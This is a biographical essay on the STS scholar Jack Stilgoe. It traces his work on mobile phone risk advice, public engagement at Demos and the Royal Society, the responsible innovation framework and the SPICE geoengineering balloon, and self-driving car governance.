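# Jack Stilgoe: career and work in science and technology policy

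## From a doctorate on mobile phone risks to Demos and the Royal Society, 2000 to 2011

Jack Stilgoe is a professor of science and technology policy at University College London (UCL). His field is science and technology studies (STS), the social science and history of how people make, use and govern science and technology. He has written on mobile phones, nanotechnology, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), self-driving vehicles and artificial intelligence. He spent much of his early career working in the kind of organisation that STS scholars usually study as outsiders.

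Stilgoe began his doctoral research at UCL in 2000 and completed his thesis in 2004. According to a profile at ritimo, he joined the London think tank Demos in January 2005, where he rose from researcher to senior researcher. By March 2010 he was a senior policy adviser at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, and he was still writing for its blog that August. He then spent a period at the University of Exeter, and by January 2014 he was back at UCL as a lecturer. According to his profile at The Conversation, he also developed a framework for responsible innovation with two public research funders and led a project on self-driving cars from 2018 to 2022.

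It is unclear exactly when Stilgoe became a professor, but it must have been after January 2014. The Conversation lists him as "Professor, UCL" for the whole of 2013 to 2023, which cannot be right for the first year or so, because the author note to *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* by Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) describes him as a lecturer. An undated profile at the European Science-Media Hub lists him as a senior lecturer in one place and an associate professor in another.

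### Experts and the public

Stilgoe's early work was part of a British argument about why people distrust scientific advice. In the 1980s the Royal Society and others campaigned for better "public understanding of science". According to Stilgoe (2007), in *The (co-)production of public uncertainty*, they hoped that a better educated public would be slower to disagree with scientists about risk. The campaign assumed that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge of it, an assumption critics called the deficit model. The best known of these critics, Brian Wynne, a professor of science studies at Lancaster University, argued that experts used the image of an ignorant public to explain objections away. He wanted researchers to examine experts' assumptions about the public as closely as they had surveyed the public's knowledge of science.

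The government's mishandling of BSE ("mad cow disease") made officials in Whitehall more willing to listen to the critics. In 2000 a House of Lords committee, worried by what it called a crisis of trust, recommended that direct dialogue with the public become a normal part of making science policy. Advocates of upstream engagement went further. They wanted to involve the public early, while people could still change the direction of a technology. Wilsdon and Willis (2004) made the case for it in the Demos pamphlet *See-through Science*. They wrote that debates about risk were important, but that people also wanted to know who would own a new technology, who would benefit and what purposes it would serve.

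### Mobile phones and the "discourse of compliance"

When Stilgoe began his doctorate, millions of people already owned mobile phones, and newspapers were reporting that the phones caused brain tumours. For his thesis, *Experts and anecdotes* (2004), he carried out 31 interviews, most of them with research scientists and scientific advisers. He started with the experts behind the main advisory reports and asked them whom else to interview. He also read committee minutes, campaigners' websites and the newly opened archive of a government advisory group. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) funded the work. The study was about experts, and Stilgoe wrote in 2007 that he had not tried to draw an accurate picture of public concern or to settle how uncertain the science was.

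The National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB) was responsible for advice on electromagnetic fields, and it reasoned from orthodox physics. Microwaves have a much lower frequency than X-rays or gamma rays and do not cause cancer in the way those do. They can heat tissue, and heating was the only effect that laboratories could reproduce consistently and explain. So the NRPB set exposure limits to prevent significant heating and regarded anything below them as safe. Some researchers had reported "non-thermal" effects at exposures too weak to heat anything. NRPB scientists found these reports interesting, but they told Stilgoe that there was a large leap from a biological effect to an effect on health. No one could derive a safe limit from such results either. One adviser said that they "didn't fit into the model to determine finite, numerical standards".

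When worried people wrote in, the NRPB replied that phones and masts complied with the guidelines. Stilgoe (2005), in *Controlling mobile phone health risks in the UK*, called this habit a "discourse of compliance". The NRPB treated compliance as the end of the discussion, and the phone industry implicitly supported this. But the letter writers had read about new studies and wanted to know whether the guidelines were still good enough, which the NRPB's reply could not answer. Nor did it help anyone who wanted to know which handset exposed the user least. According to Stilgoe, the NRPB lost credibility through these exchanges and could not regain it without changing its idea of what scientific advice was for.

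This argument is persuasive about the NRPB, but it probably understates the role of the press. A later inquiry reviewed hundreds of media reports. According to Prospect's *Safety quacks*, 79 per cent of them alleged harm to health and 9 per cent mentioned the absence of scientific evidence. The NRPB would still have faced that coverage if it had given better answers.

The inquiry, the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, began work in late 1999 under Sir William Stewart, a former government chief scientific adviser. It had two lay members, held public meetings and took evidence from activists as well as scientists. Many of its members were puzzled to learn at the meetings that people who were happy with their phones were angry about masts, although a mast exposes its neighbours to far less radiation than a handset gives its user. One member told Stilgoe that the difference was control.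 People decide whether to buy a phone and how long to talk on it, but they may wake up to find that an operator has put a mast outside.

In its 2000 report, the Stewart group recommended discouraging children from using mobile phones and tightening planning rules for masts as precautions. It also proposed a research programme that would take account of "anecdotal evidence", the phrase experts had used to dismiss people's accounts of their own symptoms. The committee that ran the programme funded three studies of electrical hypersensitivity, a contested illness in which sufferers report symptoms near weak electromagnetic fields, and one of childhood cancer near masts. It spent the last of its money on a psychosocial study of how people respond to precautionary advice. Some campaigners saw this as a sign that the experts were now studying them instead of the masts.

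The two groups of experts interpreted much the same literature very differently. Some new evidence had appeared, notably a 1999 Bristol study that was the first to suggest that phone radiation affected thinking in human volunteers, but Stilgoe did not believe this was enough to explain the change. He argued that the group's public setting, and a decision to be precautionary from the outset, had altered its assessment of the science. Stewart came close to making this point himself when he told MPs in March 2001 that, after BSE, no scientific committee would ever again say "that there is no risk". The interviews are less conclusive. One member recalled discussing public perception at almost every meeting, which fits Stilgoe's reading. Another said that the uncertainty became more apparent "when we started analysing the results", which could equally describe scientists changing their minds because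 of the data.

Stilgoe's main theoretical conclusion from this was that when experts decide how uncertain the science is and who may discuss it, they also decide what sort of people "the public" are. The NRPB kept uncertainty among specialists and treated the public as a uniform mass in need of reassurance. The Stewart group discussed uncertainty openly and distinguished the contented majority of phone users from a smaller number of people with serious questions. Stilgoe called this co-production, a term he took from the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff for the way scientific and social order take shape together. He also found the Stewart group inconsistent. When the same MPs asked Stewart whether churches or hospitals should count as sensitive sites for masts, Stewart fell back on the position his own report had criticised and said that any site would do if it met the guidelines.

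The sociologist Adam Burgess had already published a very different account in *Cellular Phones, Public Fears and a Culture of Precaution*. Burgess argued that the precaution was political and had no scientific basis, that further research was unnecessary because phones could not do the alleged harm, and that the Stewart report had made people more afraid. spiked's *Dial a scare* (2005) made a similar case more bluntly, arguing that advisers had learned from BSE that overstating a risk was safer for them than understating it. *Phone alarm*, Durodié's (2003) favourable review of Burgess's book, divided the whole field into people who use scientific evidence to criticise exaggerated fears and people who use data on perceptions to justify precaution.

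Stilgoe rejected the division between the assessment of this risk and its perception, because he thought nobody could say where one ended and the other began. He argued that accounts like Burgess's left the science unexamined, and that critics of precaution tended to picture the public as passive and unable to cope with uncertainty, as the deficit model does. He also disputed the claimed effect on public fear. He thought the Stewart group and the research committee had regained some control over the controversy, and he noted that the main protest groups wanted masts to be sited more sensibly and did not oppose the networks themselves.

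The charge about the deficit model does not answer Burgess's point, because a precaution can lack scientific support even if the people who say so have a low opinion of the public. Interviews with experts also cannot settle whether the Stewart report calmed or frightened the public. Stilgoe partly conceded this in a note, where he admitted the "marked disagreement" and called for research on how expert statements of uncertainty affect perceptions of risk. *Making sense of uncertainty and precaution*, a book chapter on the mobile phone case published the same year (2007), reported that people often accept uncertain science quite readily and are disturbed more by institutions that seem unresponsive. This finding supports Stilgoe's diagnosis of the NRPB. It is weaker support for the Stewart group's remedy, because people who can live with uncertainty may still be alarmed by official advice to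 keep phones away from children.

In March 2004 the NRPB, now chaired by Stewart, recommended lower, international exposure limits and accepted for the first time that precaution had a place in regulating electromagnetic fields. Stilgoe returned to the material in 2009 with Alfred Moore, who had studied the dispute over the MMR vaccine. They argued that experts and campaigners settle what counts as "anecdotal evidence" during a controversy rather than beforehand, and that in doing so they also mark who is an expert. This argument risks being circular, because researchers who look for a boundary between experts and lay people will generally find one.

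### Demos, 2005 onwards

At Demos, Stilgoe moved from analysing public engagement to organising it. His closest colleague was James Wilsdon, the think tank's head of science and innovation and co-author of *See-through Science*. Upstream engagement was fashionable in government by then, but it had loud opponents. The physicist Richard Jones reported in *The Stalinists of public engagement…*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that the editor of the newsletter Research Fortnight had called advocates of upstream engagement "worse than Stalinists".

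In the first pamphlet, *The public value of science* (2005), Wilsdon, Wynne and Stilgoe saw no crisis of confidence in science, and quoted a poll in which 86 per cent of people thought that it made a good contribution to society. They worried more about their allies than their opponents, because public engagement was turning into a busy profession, with its own conferences and reports, that left the habits of science unchanged. They wanted to change what they called the "software" of science, the codes and values that govern how researchers work. One obstacle was the Research Assessment Exercise, which set university funding largely by specialist publications and gave scientists little reason to spend time on anything else. They also reported unease among university scientists about the push for closer ties with business. One of the partners in the pamphlet was a research council, the Biotechnology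 and Biological Sciences Research Council, according to the press release copied in GMWatch's *Who's setting the agenda for science?* (2005).

Jones agreed with most of this but thought the Demos authors had overlooked the market. In the Soft Machines post *Uncertainties about public engagement*, he wrote that young people asked about nanotechnology might well want the money spent on the environment and world poverty, but then buy iPods, and that it was the purchases that steered industry. One of the authors replied in the comments that this was a fair criticism and a real weakness in the argument. He added that Demos had spent six months looking for a company willing to discuss its nanotechnology research in public, without finding one.

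Demos had been looking for a company to join the Nanodialogues, which Stilgoe ran. The project grew out of a 2004 report on nanotechnology by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, according to Participedia, and was funded through Sciencewise, the government's programme for public dialogue, meaning organised discussions of scientific issues among members of the public, experts and officials. It consisted of four "experiments" over two years. Demos' *Nanodialogues* lists the partners as the Environment Agency, two research councils, the development charity Practical Action and Unilever, and the subjects as regulation, research funding, development and corporate innovation. The sessions with Unilever, the company that filled the gap, ran from December 2006 to January 2007, according to Ecsite.

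Each experiment dealt with one application or setting. In one, people considered a proposal to clean polluted groundwater with nanoparticles, a much more definite subject than nanotechnology in general. Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* contrasts this with another British exercise, held over eight evenings in Halifax, which covered many possible uses. The narrower design gave participants something they could judge and gave a regulator or firm something it could act on. It also gave the partner organisation a large say in what the question was.

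*The Received Wisdom*, a third pamphlet, came closest to his thesis. Stilgoe and his co-authors used case studies and research with lay members of expert committees to argue for a more open kind of scientific advice. They did not want to replace experts with the wisdom of crowds. Expertise, in the publisher's summary quoted in Anecdote's *A new conceptualisation of expertise, advice and knowledge*, is "about more than evidence" and includes judgement and wisdom. Stilgoe was still making a version of the argument at the Royal Society. In the blog post *Not flash, just Gordon*, Stilgoe (2010) credited the official inquiry into BSE with a new model of advice, in which lay members sit on expert committees to challenge the scientists' advice, strengthen it or help to explain it.

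According to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, the organisations he advised or worked with at Demos included the Food Standards Agency, the European Space Agency, Pfizer and three research councils. He also helped on a nanotechnology project and is thanked in the acknowledgements of the resulting Demos pamphlet, whose authors included Phil Macnaghten, later his co-author on responsible innovation.

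### The Royal Society and *The Scientific Century*

Wilsdon left Demos in 2008 to become the founding director of the Royal Society's Science Policy Centre. The Society had set up the centre "to strengthen the independent voice of science" in policy, according to its *Science Policy Centre Prospectus*. Stilgoe followed him there and ran the study behind the Society's report *The Scientific Century* (2010). The project started in April 2009 and received 44 responses to its call for evidence. Its advisory group of eighteen, under the mathematician Sir Martin Taylor, included two former science ministers, a vice-president of Pfizer and Richard Jones.

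The group's recommendations were mostly about money and growth. It asked the government for a fifteen-year plan for science with rising spending and for a larger tax credit for research and development. It wanted research councils to spend a greater share of their funds on projects that scientists themselves propose, and the Treasury to appoint a chief scientific adviser. It also made recommendations on visas and science teaching. The group raised public dialogue under the fifth of six headings, as a way to help choose the "global challenges" (food security, for example) on which the councils should concentrate.

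*The Scientific Century* differs in tone from *The Public Value of Science* (2005), in which Stilgoe and his co-authors had reported scientists' worries about commercial pressure. It celebrates a 136 per cent rise in patents granted to universities between 2000 and 2008, and the nearly 14,000 people employed by university spin-out companies. This does not show that Stilgoe had changed his mind, because he was one of eight staff named in a document that belonged to the Society and its advisory group and was written to defend a budget.

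The report was well timed. Johnston (2010), in *UK science risks relegation, warns Royal Society*, covered it on the day of publication, when universities faced £600 million in cuts and a general election was approaching. The Society's press release, *Invest in science or risk relegation from the economic premier league* (2010), carried warm statements from the two former ministers and from Pfizer, but these should be read with caution because all of them were members of the advisory group. The same applies to the support of the geneticist Sir Paul Nurse, who had also sat on the group. At a discussion that June, he endorsed the case made by Martin Rees, the Society's president, according to the summary by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2010).

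The Cambridge profile calls *The Scientific Century* "influential", which is hard to check because the report was a prominent part of a successful campaign and nobody has separated its effect from the rest. The slides for Rees's 2010 talk of the same name open with "a chorus of voices" on the same theme, including reviews by the inventor James Dyson and the technology investor Hermann Hauser and reports from both Houses of Parliament. The science writer Mark Henderson later gave some of the credit for protecting the science budget in 2010 to enthusiasts who had organised online.

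### Second thoughts about public engagement

In January 2014 Stilgoe, Wilsdon and Simon Lock, a UCL colleague, introduced a special issue of the journal *Public Understanding of Science* with an essay on what two decades of public engagement had achieved. They were well placed to judge but hardly neutral, since all three had worked on engagement projects and Stilgoe sat on the Sciencewise steering group and on a research councils' advisory panel on public engagement.

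Their verdict was mixed. Scientists, funders and officials now routinely said they had moved "from deficit to dialogue", and institutions had at times taken surprising discussions seriously. Researchers had also shown how much experts' view of the public shapes encounters between the two. But Stilgoe and his colleagues had seen organisations use dialogue to shut down arguments or to win trust for decisions already made. Engagement happened overwhelmingly in universities and public bodies, although most innovation happened in companies, which was another form of Jones's 2005 objection. The groups of citizens taking part also looked "microscopic" beside global science. Engagement had become a procedure offered in response to a political problem. They wrote that people like themselves "could be accused of over-promising".

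They were evasive about whether engagement is worth its cost. They called the question almost impossible to answer, because the most valuable results may be the ones that the institution paying for the work finds inconvenient. They had a point, since a dialogue that only ever pleased its sponsor would be worthless. But if results that a sponsor ignores can count as hidden benefits, it is hard to say what failure would look like. They recognised this problem and asked for criteria to map and evaluate such side effects, but didn't propose any. Patrick Sturgis, a contributor to the same issue, raised a more basic doubt when he wrote that researchers knew rather little about whether the public were as keen on dialogue as its advocates.

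The three authors still saw value in engagement. They thought the useful question had shifted from why to promote it to when, and said they were now advising enthusiastic scientists and policymakers on when to avoid it. They wanted "publicly engaged science", in which research institutions would examine their own purposes and stop treating the public as the problem. Responsible innovation, which Stilgoe had been working on since his time at the Royal Society, was one attempt at this. They warned that politicians and companies liked the term, and that it too risked becoming a tool for getting technologies accepted.

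## Exeter, the responsible innovation framework and a cancelled geoengineering experiment

Stilgoe joined the University of Exeter in summer 2011 as a research fellow on a project led by Richard Owen, a professor of responsible innovation at its business school. Owen had trained as an environmental scientist and worked on emerging risks at the Environment Agency. The ESRC funded the project with £54,586 from June 2011 to February 2012, according to *Responsible Innovation*, Exeter's case study of the influence of Owen's research. Owen wanted to give the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the UK's largest public funders of research, a general way to handle research that might prove controversial.

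Owen had made a first attempt in 2009, when EPSRC asked him to help design a funding call on capturing carbon with nanotechnology. Applicants had to submit a register of the environmental, health and social risks of their work, estimating how uncertain each risk was and naming the person responsible for it. Most registers were narrow, and none of the applicants discussed why the research was worth doing. In 2010 he took his ideas to EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel, whose members included the sociologist Phil Macnaghten.

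EPSRC had its own reasons to listen. For *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (2016), Murphy, Parry and Walls interviewed staff who said the council had once funded mostly theoretical physics and chemistry but now funded synthetic biology, robotics and geoengineering. Its staff often mentioned the controversy over genetically modified crops. Owen and Macnaghten proposed a full framework to EPSRC that autumn and did much of the early thinking in the first half of 2011, before Stilgoe arrived. Macnaghten had led an earlier project on nanotechnology and knew a great deal about how the public discusses new technologies.

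### The 2013 framework

The best-known version is *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013), published in *Research Policy*. The authors define responsible innovation as "taking care of the future", by which they mean that people should jointly look after research and new technologies while these are still developing. Scientists, funders and others share this duty before anyone knows how a technology will turn out, whereas responsibility in law usually means working out who is to blame after something has gone wrong.

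They began with the questions that people ask about new technologies. Macnaghten and the geographer Jason Chilvers had reviewed 17 UK public dialogues, and the questions raised in them fell into three groups. Some were about products, such as how the risks and benefits would be distributed and what nobody could yet know. Others were about processes, including who was in control, who set the standards and who would take responsibility for failures. The third group was about purposes, including why researchers were doing the work, who would gain from it and what the alternatives were. Regulators deal mostly with products, and ethics committees deal with some of the processes, but few institutions are responsible for asking about purposes.

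The authors proposed four dimensions to help researchers and funders take up these questions.

- Anticipation means asking "what if?" early enough for the answer to matter. A research team might write scenarios or carry out a technology assessment, with the aim of exploring what could happen and not of predicting what will.
- Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and motives, and recognising that other people may see the problem differently. A team might adopt a code of conduct or invite a social scientist to work in the laboratory.
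- Inclusion means bringing in members of the public and others with a stake in the work, through focus groups, citizens' juries or lay members of committees. This continued the argument for upstream engagement that Stilgoe had made at Demos.
- Responsiveness means being able to change direction as a result. The authors listed moratoriums, open access, different arrangements for intellectual property and stage gates, which are reviews that a project must pass before its next phase may begin.

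Responsiveness is the most demanding of the four dimensions. A team could run scenarios and focus groups for years without changing anything, and Stilgoe and others had made much the same complaint about public engagement. Junior researchers also have the least control over responsiveness, because usually only a funder or project leader can stop or redirect a project.

### The SPICE balloon

Stilgoe and his colleagues developed the framework partly through SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project to study whether reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth, as the particles from large volcanic eruptions do. SPICE came out of a "sandpit" in March 2010, a five-day workshop where researchers who had often never met devised projects and competed for money. The organisers selected only two social scientists, and the ESRC had decided not to take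 part. One participant told Murphy and colleagues that ethics came up at the start, "kind of got lost", and returned only when the funders "realised what they'd funded". EPSRC gave SPICE £1.6 million and then added public engagement sessions and a stage gate.

The controversy concerned one small part of the project, a plan to fly a tethered helium balloon a kilometre above a Norfolk airfield in October 2011 and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose to evaporate as mist. Nobody seriously thought the water would harm anyone. The team wanted data on how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, according to *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, a June 2012 account in The Conversation. They could use the data to check the computer models they needed to design a balloon that would fly twenty times higher and might one day deliver particles to the stratosphere.

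The stage gate panel interviewed the team on 15 June 2011. Macnaghten was in the chair. The other members were Brian Wynne, the critic of the deficit model, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and Duncan McLaren, who had run Friends of the Earth Scotland. Owen had written the criteria and attended as an observer. The team had to show that it:

1. had identified the risks of the test and could keep them acceptable;
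2. would comply with the relevant regulations;
3. would communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
4. had described the possible applications and impacts of the technology and had a way of keeping them under review;
5. had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel decided that the team had met the first two criteria but had more to do on the other three, a result it called "pass pending". One panel member recalled agreeing that failing a single criterion would stop the test, which made the panel reluctant to use the word "fail". The same member thought the scientists had understood the result as a pass with some paperwork to follow. Another had expected to review a geoengineering technology and was "very uncomfortable" to find the panel discussing whether a balloon would float. Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, wrote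 on his blog the next day that the team had passed, pending further effort. He called the process exhausting but fair.

On 14 September the universities of Bristol and Cambridge and one of the funders announced that they expected to carry out the test within months. They cited the stage gate as evidence that they were acting responsibly, although the team had not yet passed it.

By then the test faced opposition. *The Guardian* had published articles raising concerns on 31 August, and on 26 September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Chris Huhne, the energy and climate secretary. They argued that the test violated an international decision on geoengineering made under the Convention on Biological Diversity and would weaken Britain's position in climate talks. The ETC Group, known for its campaign against nanotechnology, led the effort, but Friends of the Earth also signed, according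 to Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice* (2011). By the end of that week the test had been postponed until spring 2012, officially to allow more engagement with interested groups.

Watson announced the cancellation in May 2012. (Cressey reported it for *Nature* on 15 May, in *Canceled*, so the date Murphy and colleagues give, 17 October 2012, must be wrong.) Watson gave three reasons in a statement published in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. First, there were no international rules for such experiments, and Watson thought that even a harmless demonstration was "somewhat premature", though many colleagues disagreed. Second, two people involved had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before SPICE began. Third, discussing these matters properly would take so long that the data would come too late to be useful to the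 project.

The patent applicants were Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer responsible for the balloon, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the sandpit, where mentors advised on which projects to fund. Davidson said he had stayed out of the discussions of SPICE and that EPSRC had known he might have intellectual property in the area. The team also said that the funders knew of the potential conflict before they awarded the grant. Watson and others in the project learned the details only a year into the work. Another mentor, Tim Kruger, told Cressey that he was "not very happy" to find out so late. The research councils began an external investigation, and Cressey reported no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly. Hunt said that engineers routinely seek patents and that any income would go to climate charities.

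In the discussion thread *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012), the engineer Stephen Salter did not accept the patent as a reason to stop, pointing out that a patent does not prevent research. The application also covered solid particles, while the test would have used water.

### What the framework did and did not cause

The stage gate kept the balloon on the ground in October 2011, or at least allowed EPSRC to keep it there. Hunt explained the cancellation more bluntly than Watson, saying that the team was still waiting for permission and that "it's their money". Peter Cox, who had directed the sandpit, agreed that the uncleared stage gate was reason enough for a postponement. But the panel never reconvened, so nobody judged whether the team had met the last three criteria. The press coverage and the campaigners' letter came between the panel's meeting and the postponement,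 and it is hard to know how firmly EPSRC would have insisted on the extra work without them.

The patent dispute had a separate origin. None of the five criteria mentioned ownership, which is surprising because members of the public so often ask who will gain from a technology. Without the delay, however, the details of the patent application would probably have become a problem only after the balloon had flown. The public engagement sessions also had some influence. The team concluded from them that people would not consider the test separately from what it might lead to, which fits Watson's worry about going ahead without rules.

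The framework was one of several causes of the cancellation, and it contributed mainly by slowing the project down. A funder quoted in Exeter's case study gave a roughly accurate account, saying that the team decided "in part as a response" to the reviews. In a shorter summary, the University of Exeter left out this qualification and presented the cancellation as a result of responsible innovation. Stilgoe deserves little credit or blame for the stage gate, because he joined the project after Owen had written the criteria and the panel had met.

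The rest of SPICE continued, but the cancellation left the engineers without the measurements they needed to test their models, so they turned to kites and laboratory work instead. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 study of geoengineering, thought the team had done the right thing but called it a shame. He also described the balloon as an "optional extra".

### *Experiment Earth*

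Stilgoe continued to work with the SPICE scientists. He wrote *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013) with Watson and Kirsty Kuo, another member of the project. They suggested that the row over the balloon had been useful as an informal public assessment of the technology.

He developed this into a book, *Experiment Earth* (Stilgoe, 2015), which drew on three years of research among the scientists. He objected to people talking about geoengineering as if it already existed. The physicist David Keith had called it "cheap and technically easy" to cool the planet with sulphuric acid particles, and ethicists and lawyers then asked what would happen if someone did. In *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015), a shorter article making the same argument, he claimed that such questions make an untested idea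 seem inevitable. SPICE had given him some evidence. Climate scientists who looked at volcanic eruptions marvelled at how little material it took to cool the Earth, but the engineers who had to get the material up there were struck by how much energy they would need.

Stilgoe proposed treating geoengineering as a social experiment from the start. In 1980, the social theorist David Collingridge had described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change is slow and expensive. Stilgoe thought governments could act without predicting the harm, provided they kept the technology open to correction. They should therefore ask who designs an experiment, what question it is meant to answer and who has agreed to take part.

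Stilgoe mainly compared geoengineering with genetically modified crops in France. Researchers ran thousands of field trials there in the decade to 1996 without attracting much attention. In the following decade the trials became the focus of a national argument about the future of farming, and activists destroyed some of them. Because that argument went well beyond the trials' physical risks, Stilgoe opposed a rule, favoured by Keith among others, that would leave experiments with a small enough physical effect to scientists alone. SPICE's physical effect was easily small enough for the rule to cover it. He preferred slow research on modest budgets, with engineers, climate scientists and social scientists working together and the public involved.

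Hunt had already made the main opposing argument in 2012, when he said that geoengineering would probably be affordable enough for some country to try it whether or not anyone had agreed to rules, and that it was better to do "sensible, level-headed research" beforehand than to manage a crisis later. Stilgoe regarded this kind of reasoning as fatalism. It may be, but a technology doesn't have to be inevitable to be worth preparing for, and if Hunt is right, the slow research Stilgoe preferred could mean knowing less when a crisis comes. Stilgoe did not oppose all research. Lempert (2016), reviewing his book alongside Keith's for *Science and Public Policy*, noted that both authors recommended it, "one more enthusiastically than the other". Lempert found both books fascinating but was not confident that either had solved how to govern the research.

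The book has other weaknesses. Calling every new technology a social experiment may not help anyone decide which experiments to allow, and Stilgoe acknowledged the risk that the phrase would become meaningless. He was also gentle with the Royal Society, his former employer. Its 2009 report had helped to spread the idea of geoengineering as a "plan B" and of stratospheric particles as a cheap and effective option, the kind of promises he criticised elsewhere.

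### Adoption in the UK and Europe

EPSRC adopted the framework as policy in October 2013 but changed anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness to "anticipate, reflect, engage and act", or AREA. Owen said that EPSRC "felt more comfortable" with these terms and that the meaning was the same. In the text, the meaning is mostly the same. Under "act", researchers should still use what they learn to influence the direction of their work. The council also said that it did not want to be prescriptive and that close consideration might be unwarranted for some research.

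UK funders still use the AREA framework. EPSRC kept it when updating its page on the framework in January 2026. In July 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now includes the research councils, still listed AREA as guidance in its *Responsible innovation*. Students at EPSRC's doctoral training centres take compulsory training in responsible innovation, according to the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation*. The University of Reading warns applicants in *Ethics and Responsible Research* that UKRI assessors will score their approach to it. A broader version of the framework may be coming, since an EPSRC action plan on equality and diversity (2026) refers to a UKRI framework for responsible research and innovation.

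In Europe the influence is harder to separate from other people's work. The European Commission was already developing "responsible research and innovation", largely through its official René von Schomberg, when it invited Owen to an expert meeting in March 2011. It later made the idea part of Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014. Stilgoe sat on the expert group that wrote a report for the Commission on options for strengthening responsible research and innovation. A Commission official called the framework developed by Owen and his colleagues "an important input", but did so in a statement supplied for Exeter's case study.

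That case study describes the framework as "developed by Prof Owen" and mentions Stilgoe as his research fellow. Universities submitted case studies to a national assessment that helped to decide their funding, so Exeter had good reason to put its own professor first. The case study's shorter summary also says that Owen wrote a report for the Commission on policy options, which may be the one by Stilgoe's expert group. EPSRC thanks Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe together. Probably Owen started the work and persuaded EPSRC to adopt it, he and Macnaghten tried out its ideas on SPICE, and Stilgoe, as first author, did much to shape the version that most academics cite. Owen was first author of a related six-author book chapter, which has 639 citations in the Scopus database.

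### Vague, procedural and weak against business?

Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues conceded early that responsible innovation was vague, writing in their 2013 chapter *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that the term "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice". Macnaghten, Owen, Stilgoe and others later described the same vagueness more favourably, as "interpretively flexible". Murphy and colleagues defended it best, comparing the collaboration between scientists, social scientists and funders to the historian Peter Galison's "trading zones", in which groups of physicists cooperated through a simple shared language without agreeing on everything. Loose wording probably helped EPSRC to accept the framework, but the loose wording of "pass pending" also allowed the SPICE team to announce a test that the panel had not approved.

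Critics also worry that researchers will treat the framework as a procedure. Owen answered that a tick-box approach would never work, and EPSRC still tells applicants in its guidance on healthcare research that there is no checklist. But scoring still gives applicants an incentive to write a good paragraph about responsibility, and it is not clear that anything else changes. When researchers at Cranfield University began *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot study using surveys and interviews with EPSRC-funded researchers and students, they noted that little empirical work existed on whether the training changes how people design things.

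The objection about commercial interests is the most serious. EPSRC could delay the balloon because it was funding the project, and nobody has that power over a company spending its own money. Stilgoe and his co-authors designed the framework for research councils but argued that it applied more widely. Owen tried it with a team developing new products at the fund manager Fidelity International, though a firm that volunteers for such an exercise can ignore the result.

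Stilgoe has feared since at least 2012 that responsible innovation would become a tool for getting technologies accepted. That year he, Owen and Macnaghten raised this concern about the Commission's version. UKRI's current definition suggests they were right to worry, because it includes removing barriers to the adoption of new products and research among the aims of responsible innovation.

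## UCL and the study of self-driving vehicles

Private companies paid for most of the work on self-driving vehicles, so no research council could delay it as EPSRC had delayed the SPICE balloon test. But the companies needed public roads, and by 2016 they were testing unfinished software on them. This was a social experiment of the kind Stilgoe had described in *Experiment Earth*.

Stilgoe wrote his main paper on the subject, *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), during a sabbatical year at the University of Colorado Boulder. It described how the technology and society were learning about each other. The software was learning to drive from data, while legislators, regulators and drivers had yet to work out who was liable for a crash, how much safety to demand and what counted as reckless.

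### A death in Florida

In May 2016 Joshua Brown, a Tesla enthusiast, died near Williston, Florida, when his Model S hit a white truck that was crossing the highway. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering within a lane and adjusting speed, and was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. Neither Brown nor the car braked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Autopilot had been on for 37 and a half minutes of a 40-minute journey and that Brown's hands had been off the wheel for 37 of them. He would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck. Investigators learned from the car's data that the car had failed to detect the truck, but not why.

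The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, assessed Autopilot as a collection of driver aids, and its main recommendation was that drivers read the manual. But the NTSB also blamed the design of Autopilot, which had let Brown stop paying attention for so long. Stilgoe thought NHTSA had missed an opportunity. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had been promising full autonomy within a few years, so it was unsurprising that some owners behaved as if they already had it.

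The paper's central contrast is between machine learning and social learning. Engineers cannot write a rule for every situation on the road, so they train neural networks on huge amounts of driving data, from which the software derives its own rules. Tesla pooled data from all its cars so that data from one could improve the software in the others. Stilgoe uses "social learning" to mean how a society and its institutions make sense of something new. It is slower and needs information that people outside the company can examine. Even engineers often cannot explain a neural network's decisions, and Tesla kept most of its data to itself. Stilgoe called this a "privatization of learning".

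Tesla said its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot by the end of 2016. Its report to California's vehicle regulator for that year covered four test cars, which drove 550 miles. Their system failed or needed a human to take over every three miles on average. When the magazine Consumer Reports called for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla replied that it made decisions using "real-world data, not speculation by media", but outsiders could not check the data.

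Stilgoe wanted companies to share data on crashes and near misses and to fit their cars with recorders like those on aircraft, so that investigators did not have to depend on a manufacturer's goodwill. He wanted regulators to ask how the systems worked and what they were for, as well as how often they crashed. He preferred policies that started from a transport problem. His example was Vision Zero, Sweden's strategy for reducing road deaths, which deals with roads, laws and habits as well as cars.

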